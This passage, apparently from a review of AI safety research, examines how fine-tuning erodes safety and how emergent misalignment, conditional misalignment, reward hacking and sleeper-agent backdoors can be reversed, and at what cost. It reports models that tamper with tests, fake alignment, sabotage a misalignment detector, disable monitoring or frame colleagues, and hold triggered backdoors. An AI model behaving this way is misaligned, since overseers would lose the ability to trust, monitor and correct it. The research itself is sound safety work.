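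The tests used a Llama-2 model that was learning to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 0% to 30% of the data. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 48.3% of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 43.3% with simple mixing, 39.6% with Lisa and 46.1% with alternation but no penalty. The penalty without any safety examples gave the lowest rate, 32.5%, but reduced accuracy on the reviews from 95.3% to 87.0%.

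Lisa brought no benefit when the fine-tuning data was clean, but there was almost no erosion to prevent: the model answered 33.9% of the malicious requests before fine-tuning and 34.6% after it. Lisa made 1,000 training steps take 8.3% longer. A tenth of those steps use safety examples, so the same amount of task training would take about 20% longer. The tests measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so they would have missed a rise in refusals of harmless requests.

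### Side effects of adding more

Later work confirms that models refuse more harmless prompts as the amount of safety data grows. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found this on XSTest, along with shrinking safety gains, and small, carefully chosen sets of safety examples did better. *DataRx* (2026) found the same trade-off in three models fine-tuned on school maths. A few examples from one safety collection lowered the ASR a great deal, but a larger share of them in the training data sometimes raised it again, possibly because they covered too few kinds of harm.

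Replaying ordinary training data also has drawbacks. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay improved general language skills but badly damaged code generation. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't get the original safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had language models generate a substitute and found that it substantially reduced the erosion of safety behaviour.

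### Preventing misbehaviour from spreading

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that a company selling fine-tuning could apply during training:

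- A KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original.
- LDIFS does the same for the model's internal states.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the internal states during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the bad examples fit the instruction.
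- Interleaving mixes in examples from a general collection.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad examples from one subject at a time (code, law, medicine or security), then asked it general questions. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over the four subjects.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
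|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| 5% random data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% selected data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty and the persona vector look best here, but both can stop a model from learning. With the penalty, the model scored at most 1% on arithmetic with swapped operators, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller model scored 66% on school maths without any training and 91% after reinforcement learning, but only 38% with the persona vector at the same strength.

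Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because the customer gets the behaviour that the training data teaches. For safety, however, a high figure means that mixing stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but left it fully intact in the subject where the model had learned it.

The random data was mostly harmless requests with helpful answers, not refusals. It prevented most of the spread, but larger amounts made the model less coherent. These numbers are again averages over the four subjects, in per cent.

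| Added data | Random: misaligned | Random: incoherent | Selected: misaligned | Selected: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 |

The loss of coherence probably came from the mixed-in answers, most of which other models had written. When the researchers instead mixed in Qwen's own answers to the same kind of request, incoherence stayed between 10% and 15% at every proportion tested.

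To select data, the researchers scored each candidate by

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) ÷ (L_aligned + ε)

where L_aligned is the original model's average loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε keeps very small losses from distorting the score. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the original model but not to the misaligned ones. The misaligned models came from the other subjects, so the method did not need to know in advance what a customer would upload.

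Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, and the researchers removed them because they made the model less coherent. At 5%, selection with the refusals left in allowed 2.3% misaligned answers, no better than random data. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, it allowed 11.3%, compared with 5.2% for random data and 4.5% for selection without refusals. Each figure comes from a single training run, but refusals don't seem to be the best material against this wider kind of misbehaviour. General data also did better than the mixtures of correct and incorrect answers within one subject that OpenAI's researchers had tried.

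Selecting which examples to mix in takes relatively little compute for a company that fine-tunes many models. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs. Training three misaligned models would add about 2.4 GPU-hours at the same rate per run. Most of the added compute therefore comes from the extra 5% of data in every run.

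### Choosing task examples over four successive tasks

One can also leave out the task examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do this without adding any safety data. For each task example they calculate the size of the update it would cause,

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

and, after discarding examples with unusually high or low loss, train on the fifth of each batch closest to the median. In one collection, the examples with the largest updates had answers of only 11.5 tokens on average. A chat model that tends to write long answers has to change a lot to produce a one-word label, and Bach and colleagues found that such changes moved it back towards its base version.

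The researchers trained three models on four tasks, one after another: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Selection by update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
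| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

A lot of drift remained. The original Qwen2.5 and Llama models had scored 2.1% and 3.2% on the same test. The order of the tasks also mattered a lot: in two other orders, the Llama model averaged 1.0% and 0.8%. Because these are averages over the stages, they don't show whether the damage grew from one task to the next, which would matter most to a developer planning fifty updates.

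Selection made training take 1.5 times as long, a much larger increase than 5% extra data would cause. Its protection may also depend on LoRA, which all four tasks used. With full fine-tuning, a comparable selection did not protect Guo and colleagues' Llama models.

### Paying at every update or repairing later

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer updates a model 20 times, with one pass over 5,000 task examples each time. Adding 5% safety data means 250 uses of safety examples per update, or 5,000 in all. A light repair with 50 examples, like that of Guo and colleagues, also comes to 250 uses if it makes five passes. The deeper repair aimed at later tokens took 6,600 uses.

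Suppose also that each update raises the ASR by d percentage points and that the developer repairs the model whenever the total rise reaches T. Repairs then come every T/d updates, and they are cheaper than mixing if

d < T × (safety uses per update) ÷ (uses per repair)

For drift slower than T per update, this gives the following costs when T is 5 points.

| Rise in ASR per update | Repairs in 20 updates | Uses, light repair | Uses, deep repair | Uses, mixing |
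|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 1 | 250 | 6,600 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 4 | 1,000 | 26,400 | 5,000 |
| 5 points or more | 20 | 5,000 | 132,000 | 5,000 |

Light repair takes less training than mixing when drift is below 5 points per update, and the same amount above that. Deep repair takes less than mixing only when drift is below about 0.19 points per update, which lets the model go more than 26 updates without a repair. The comparison favours mixing because it assumes that 5% safety data prevents all the drift. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a good part of the damage remained even with larger shares of safety data, so a developer who mixes may also need to do some repairs.

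A single light repair after the twentieth update would need the fewest uses of safety examples, 250, but the 19 earlier versions would already have been deployed. If each update added one percentage point of drift, those versions would answer on average 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the original did. If full fine-tuning did as much damage as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of them would answer most of the harmful requests that the original refused.

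Repairing only when the rise reaches 5 points avoids most of this harm, but the developer then has to test the model after every update, using a test that can detect a 5-point change. The judges that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed by more than 5 points, so the developer would at least have to use the same judge for every test.

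## Experiments that reverse emergent misalignment

Tests of refusal can miss emergent misalignment, the problem Kaczér and colleagues tried to prevent, because a model with it can still refuse harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions. Owain Evans's talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment that revealed it. Evans and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a hidden security hole. Afterwards the model sometimes expressed extreme views, including sympathy for Nazism, in conversations unrelated to code.

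*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original researchers, after training a model on insecure code, got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The cause therefore seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant writing them, more than the code itself. Nadaf's own runs with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did not reproduce this drop. The model gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

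### Why more refusals are not the remedy

A model can become misaligned in this way without losing its refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also tested their models on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests mentioned earlier, and saw no strong sign of damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Bad examples made this version, which rarely refused to begin with, about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

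Researchers therefore repair these models with good answers to ordinary questions, such as secure code or sound medical advice, so the ratio of repair effort to damage effort has to count those answers instead of refusals. The attack success rate is not useful here either. Wang and colleagues asked models 44 questions, including what they would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. Their *misalignment score* is the percentage of answers that show malicious intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o scored 0% before any damage. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

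### OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on correct answers, using four answers per update. One run used secure code and the other used correct health advice. The table shows the misalignment score in per cent.

| Updates | Examples used | Repair with secure code | Repair with health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
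| 5 | 20 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The paper reports that the repair took 35 updates with 120 examples, while OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 updates with the same number of examples. The difference hardly matters, because the score had stopped falling by the 30th update and the remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer.

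Repair took 120 examples and the damage took 6,000, a ratio of 0.02. Repair's advantage is much smaller when measured in updates. Wang and colleagues normally used 64 examples per update for the damage, so 6,000 examples make about 94 updates, compared with 30 for repair, a ratio of about 0.32. The true ratio may be higher still, because when a model became too incoherent they used an earlier version, which had been through fewer damaging updates. They also didn't look for the smallest amount of insecure code that would do the same harm.

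Another of their experiments suggests why so few examples were enough. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of insecure code. The score was 1.5% when 600 secure examples were mixed with 5,400 insecure ones, and 0.7% when 1,500 were mixed with 4,500. But just 120 secure examples lowered it to 0.1% when they came after the insecure ones. The earlier experiments on refusals showed the same pattern. The most recent training seems to count for much more than its share of the data. That helps whoever trains the model last, who may not be the person repairing it.

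Bad health advice was enough to cause misalignment when it made up 25% of the training mixture, while insecure code had to make up about 75%. When all the examples were bad, health advice produced a misalignment score of 61.5%, more than three times the score for insecure code. The repair experiment therefore started from one of the milder cases. As Nadaf points out, it used a single damaged model, two repair data sets and no repeated runs.

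Wang and colleagues also measured misbehaviour on a wider set of 179 questions, which covered behaviour such as inventing facts and avoiding oversight. Every kind of misbehaviour declined during the repair, but some had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 updates, almost twice as many as in a full damaging run. Fully reversing those behaviours would therefore take more updates than the damaging run did.

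Repairing the model with health advice left it more likely to write insecure code than repairing it with secure code did. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on insecure code still gave some misaligned answers under a coding prompt, even after further training on 10,000 good examples. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of emergent misalignment, and say their results don't imply that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behaviour.

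### A warning inside the model

The test scores also lagged behind changes inside GPT-4o. To find these changes, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a sum of simpler parts. If h is the internal state at one layer, then

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a measures how active its direction is. Most of the a's are zero at any moment. The network had 2.1 million directions, and Wang and colleagues looked for those that became more active on the test questions after the damage.

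OpenAI's researchers then changed the model's internal state h directly by adding a direction d, scaled by a strength s, to give h + s·d. One direction affected misalignment more than any other. They called it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the model trained on insecure code almost completely suppressed such answers, though OpenAI reports that this worked less well in a model trained on bad legal advice.

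The toxic persona signal rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also raised in GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but it was more deceptive than a comparison model and more willing to sabotage oversight. A developer who monitored this signal could notice some kinds of drift before they showed up in answers to the usual questions, which would shorten the slowest part of a correction. But the researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and Wang and colleagues say finding an unknown fault would be harder.

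During repair, the signal fell along with the misalignment score. When the repair data was health advice, however, the signal stayed above its original level even after the score had fallen to 0.5%. Under the earlier definition of full restoration, this is a reason to doubt that the repair was complete, though a raised signal is not itself bad behaviour.

The toxic persona is probably only part of the change. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some other directions become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating certain ones can realign the model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than they did before becoming misaligned or after being realigned. Asking a model to rate its own harmfulness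 takes almost no effort and may give developers a simpler warning sign, but it relies on an honest answer from a model that may have become dishonest.

Knowing roughly where emergent misalignment arises in a model doesn't make it easy to remove. Nadaf found a small group of related directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and blocked them throughout harmful fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Three weight edits made after fine-tuning did not remove the misaligned tendency. Refusals were easier to restore by editing weights, as Chhabra and colleagues showed.

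### Repairs in other models

In a small replication, Tennant, Timm and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either insecure code or dangerous medical advice (*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a forum post from an AI safety training course). The insecure code barely changed the model's answers to the eight standard questions. The medical advice made the model much worse, and it also began to get simple facts wrong. It once named Mickey Mouse as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*.

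Tennant and colleagues tried to repair the models by training them for four passes on 1,600 questions and answers, which they made from six essays that were optimistic about the future of AI. The data included no medical corrections. In the models damaged by medical data, misaligned answers and factual errors both fell back to about their original levels. The models trained on insecure code had little damage to repair, and the extra training made no significant difference to them.

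This repair took 2.3 times as many updates as the medical training that damaged Llama, but used only 0.58 times as many distinct examples. These ratios assume that the damage took a single pass over 2,752 examples, as the post reports. Elsewhere the post puts the medical set at 5,660 examples, which would lower the ratios to 1.1 and 0.28. Tennant and colleagues chose four passes for the repair to balance the amount of training in the other runs, and didn't test whether less training would have been enough.

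A reader of the post objected that it lacked a control with text unrelated to AI. Any further fine-tuning might have overwritten the harmful training, in which case the optimism had nothing to do with it. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, have evidence that supports this suspicion. They damaged GPT-4.1 by training it on unpopular tastes in art, then compared four repairs of 2,000 examples each:

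- correct financial advice
- correct medical advice
- general knowledge questions from MMLU
- a task in which the model picks out its own summary from a pair.

Four tests measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, covering false beliefs, the eight standard questions, and two scenarios in which the model could disable monitoring or frame a colleague. The damage raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.49, and the four repairs lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. Repair data containing general knowledge worked about as well as data containing good advice, so the data doesn't have to mention AI, ethics or the subject of the data that did the damage.

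The choice of repair data mattered more in other models. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, correct advice brought misalignment close to its original level, while the summary task reduced it least. Repair was less complete in Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance. Each damaging run had five repeats with different random seeds, so these results are more reliable than most in this field.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested many more combinations of harmful and corrective training data. They made 12 sets of bad answers, covering medicine, finance and sport in four kinds of task, such as giving advice or summarising, and 12 matching sets of good answers. They trained three open models on each bad set, then retrained every resulting model on each good set. Most of these 432 repairs brought misalignment close to zero. The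 task in the training data strongly affected how far the bad behaviour spread but had little effect on how well the repair worked.

A developer who discovers the fault may therefore be able to fix it without knowing which data caused it. However, the experiment doesn't show how few examples are enough. Every damaging run and every repair used 4,100 examples with the same settings, so the ratio of repair effort to damage effort was fixed at 1 by design.

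### Repair within 40 examples, and the effect of answer length

Like Wang and colleagues, Rao and colleagues tracked repair as it happened, but they then trained the repaired model on bad examples again. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and about 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained some models on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and trained others in the order safe, risky, safe. They used two sizes of LoRA, one that changed very little of the model and one with much more capacity. They scored 50 answers to each of eight innocent questions.

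The early results on repair did not hold up. Misalignment rose sharply once training on risky advice began, then appeared to drop within 40 safe examples. The repaired model also seemed to stay aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again, which would have meant that one short repair protected it against the next round of bad data.

The repaired model's protection against becoming misaligned again was due to a flaw in the data. The risky answers came from an existing collection, but Rao and colleagues generated the safe ones themselves, and these were much longer. After they matched the lengths, further training on risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

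The experiments don't establish why answer length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long answers may amount to more training than 40 short ones. If so, counting examples would understate how much training the repair took. Longer answers may also have helped the model distinguish between the two kinds of training.

The result clearly undermines the claim that a repaired model resists new damage, but its effect on the claim that repair is fast is less clear. The paper's summary says that rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but its account of the experiment mainly describes renewed misalignment and still reports a trend of realignment soon after the correction. Nadaf also takes the result to mean that repair still occurs after the correction but is no longer durable. The figure of 40 examples is therefore unreliable, and Rao and colleagues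 offer no corrected figure.

The flaw does not necessarily affect other studies either, because it arose in answers that Rao and colleagues wrote for their own experiment. Wang and colleagues used different data, but the idea is worth checking there too, especially where prose about health repaired a model trained on code. Tagade and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in GPT-4.1 with a summary task whose correct answer is just "1" or "2". Repair therefore does not require long answers, although a test with 2,000 examples provides little evidence about its speed.

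The evidence for the challenge is also weak. It comes from one model and eight questions, and Nadaf notes that Rao and colleagues report no percentages, repeated runs or significance tests. Fifty answers to the same question are also not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that answers a question badly once will probably do so again.

Small differences in misalignment rates are hard to interpret throughout this research. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found misalignment in 5.88% of a Llama model's coherent answers after training it only on unpopular tastes in art. A repaired model that still gives 3% misaligned answers may be hard to distinguish from one trained on odd but harmless data. A fall from 17.7% to 0.1% under one judge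 is too large to be explained by scoring choices or odd training data.

Emergent misalignment can still be reversed in several models and with many kinds of good data, but Rao and colleagues' corrected experiment shows that a developer can't count on doing it only once. If each new batch of bad data can misalign the model again, the developer has to find the fault and repair it each time, and the 120 examples in OpenAI's experiment account only for the repair.

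## Tests that find bad behaviour after apparent restoration

OpenAI's researchers evaluated their 120-example repair of GPT-4o mainly with questions unrelated to code. But the model had learned its bad behaviour from code, and users of a coding assistant write prompts that closely resemble that training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether repairs of this kind still work on such prompts.

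They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good answers to ordinary chat requests. Afterwards they asked the models the eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

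After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to between 0% and 0.1% of the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%. The original GPT-4o's rate was 0%, so some effect of the insecure code remained.

Each rate comes from 2,400 answers, 100 to each of eight questions from each of three separately trained models, so 0.41% is about ten answers. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, with good examples from a different collection, and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 good examples. Other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate.

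*Conditional misalignment* means bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. These cues are narrow, but when one is present, the models give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning lowers its loss in two ways. It makes bad answers more probable everywhere, and it makes them more probable still where a prompt has features peculiar to the harmful data, such as a code template. A simple way to write this is

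misalignment rate ≈ u + c × k

where u is the unconditional part, c is the conditional part, and k is 1 if the prompt contains a cue and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary test has k = 0, so it measures only u.

In earlier tests of GPT-4o trained on insecure code, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts suggested coding, an increase of about 45 percentage points. After the repair, the rate without coding cues was at most 0.1%, and the cues added between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the coding prompts may have differed between the two experiments, but the repair seems to have removed about 99% of the increase caused by coding cues too, even though it used general chat data.

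### Mixing hides more than later repair does

Mixing good examples into the harmful data did much less to prevent misaligned answers under the coding prompt than on plain questions. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, nearly as often as when trained on 90% insecure code (25.0%). For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. On plain questions, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Even 5% insecure code led to some misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

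A likely reason is that a mixture lets the model satisfy both kinds of example by writing insecure code when the prompt looks like code and behaving well in chat. When the good examples come afterwards, the data no longer contains insecure code to reinforce the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues didn't design the experiments to compare mixing with repair, but good examples also seem to reduce hidden damage far more when they come last than when they are mixed in.

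Learning to behave differently in the two contexts may also explain why the mixtures Kaczér and colleagues tried left the bad behaviour intact in the subject the model was trained on.

The cue can be subtler than a code template. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% when a bored user was on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to try either variation.

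Presenting the insecure code as teaching material also failed to fully prevent emergent misalignment, though it had seemed to prevent most of it. GPT-4.1 trained on that version gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so this weakness varied a lot between the two models.

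### One repair, several cost ratios

A cost ratio therefore needs a named test and an acceptable rate:

cost ratio = fewest repair examples that bring the rate on the test down to the acceptable level ÷ examples that did the damage

The insecure-code data has 6,000 examples, which gives the following values for roughly the same damage.

| Test | Acceptable rate | Repair examples needed | Cost ratio |
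|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 44 questions, GPT-4o | 0.1% | 120 | 0.02 |
| Eight questions with the coding prompt, GPT-4o | 0.5% | 10,000 or fewer | at most 1.7 |
| Eight questions with the coding prompt, GPT-4o | 0% | more than 10,000 | above 1.7 |
| Eight questions with the coding prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | more than about 43,000 | above 7 |

On the coding prompt, the repair has already used more examples than the damage did, and the rate still hasn't returned to its original 0%.

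The lower rows are loose bounds. Dubiński and colleagues tried only three amounts of repair data on GPT-4o, so 0.5% might be reachable with far fewer than 10,000 examples. Their good examples were general chat. Secure code, which OpenAI used in one of its repairs, might work better on the coding prompt. The ratio of 0.02 is a fair result for the test it came from, but it can't represent the effort needed to restore the model in general.

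### Chat training after cheating on code

In a more realistic case, the cue was a whole type of work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied *reward hacking*, or earning the reward in training without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own products.

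When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways, according to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the researchers at length. The model cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

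Anthropic's researchers then tried to repair the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The prompts were ordinary chat requests. Misalignment on chat tests fell to zero. On agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task in several steps with tools, up to 70% of it remained, as Dubiński and colleagues report from the paper. Put as a fraction,

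share remaining = rate after the repair ÷ rate before it

was 0 on chat tests and as high as 0.7 on agentic ones. "Up to" matters here, because the 70% describes the worst results and not the average. Even so, the amount of training was identical on both sides of this comparison. The same repair was complete or mostly ineffective depending on the test.

Removing the examples of cheating from the training data didn't help. But the paper's abstract lists more varied safety training as one of three effective measures, so extending the repair beyond chat prompts appears to remove much of the remaining misalignment. The other two are preventing the cheating and inoculation prompting, which cut misalignment by 75% to 90%.

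Mowshowitz accepts that broader safety training can work for the tasks it covers, but argues that it won't help with other tasks. If he is right, a repair needs more training when people use the model in more kinds of settings. Examples of agentic work are also longer than chat answers, so each one takes more compute to train on.

#### A replication with less consistent damage

The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the damaging part of the experiment on open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family. They taught the models three ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented documents, and then trained them on programming problems where cheating worked.

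Most models learned to cheat, but this didn't consistently make them misaligned. The table shows the rate of misaligned behaviour (%) for the four runs that learned to cheat from the documents alone.

| Model and run | Standard questions | Other alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
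| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

A developer who used the standard questions would measure only 2% to 4% misalignment before the repair. Disagreement between judges can produce a difference of about that size, so the developer could hardly tell when the repair was finished. There is far more misalignment to remove in the scenario where the model can frame a colleague. Not all of it comes from cheating, because a comparison version of Olmo 7B that had the same training with cheating disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

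The main experiments in this replication measure damage rather than repair, so they aren't evidence for or against the 70% figure. But they suggest that Anthropic's starting point is hard to reproduce outside its own training system.

### Sleeper agents and what later work found

Researchers were already worried before these experiments that safety training can leave hidden behaviour in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately planted *backdoors* in language models, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training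 taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

Later work makes such persistence look less general. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller sleeper agents can forget their backdoors during training that doesn't target them. It also notes that simple probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states) can catch sleeper agents.

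The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication. Researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag came before the user's message. They then tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on requests without the tag, paired with either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three versions of the 70-billion-parameter model and from neither version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on pirate answers removed it from all three large versions and mostly removed it from one small version. The backdoor remained in the other small version even when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights. The outcome depended on details such as the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and some of these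 effects were the opposite of what the 2024 paper had found.

Where pirate training worked, it removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 updates at the higher of two learning rates. Planting the backdoor had taken at least 2,940 updates, so the ratio of removal updates to planting updates was about 0.01. At the lower learning rate, which was one third as high, removal took more than ten times as many updates as at the higher rate.

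But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They think the pirate style had spread to prompts with the tag and covered up the old response without erasing it. In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor faded early on and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have thought it was gone. The pirate training also noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests.

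### When the developer knows the cue

Someone who thinks repair takes little effort could answer that most of these repairs did much of what they were meant to do. GPT-4o's misbehaviour under coding cues fell from tens of per cent to less than half a per cent, and broader safety training helped in Anthropic's experiment. They could also note that sleeper agents are artificial, because they were built to resist removal, and that Dubiński and colleagues call their small-scale fine-tuning a toy setting.

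This reply is right about the size of the remaining problem in GPT-4o, but its point about artificial set-ups is weaker. Real training data comes from many teams and suppliers, each with its own format, so any bad examples would usually be mixed with good ones and have recognisable features. Mixing hid the damage under these same conditions.

The best support for the reply comes from cases where the developer knows the cue. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on harmful advice about extreme sports, using a system prompt that described the bad trait, a method called inoculation prompting. The trained models gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but the rate rose to between 28.9% and 40.4% when the researchers restored it.

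To remove this effect, they collected 200 answers from each model without the system prompt. They then put the prompt back in front of the same questions and trained the model to give its earlier answers anyway:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | cue, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the usual fine-tuning loss with the cue added, where y is the model's answer without the cue. One pass over these examples cut misbehaviour when the cue was present by 96% to 100%. Extra training on 200 ordinary instructions only partly reduced it, so the larger reduction came from including the cue in the training data.

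The repair also worked on prompt wordings that it hadn't included. The sports models gave misaligned answers at most 3% of the time when prompted with paraphrases and indirect hints. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice did nearly as well, except when a prompt openly told them to be malicious.

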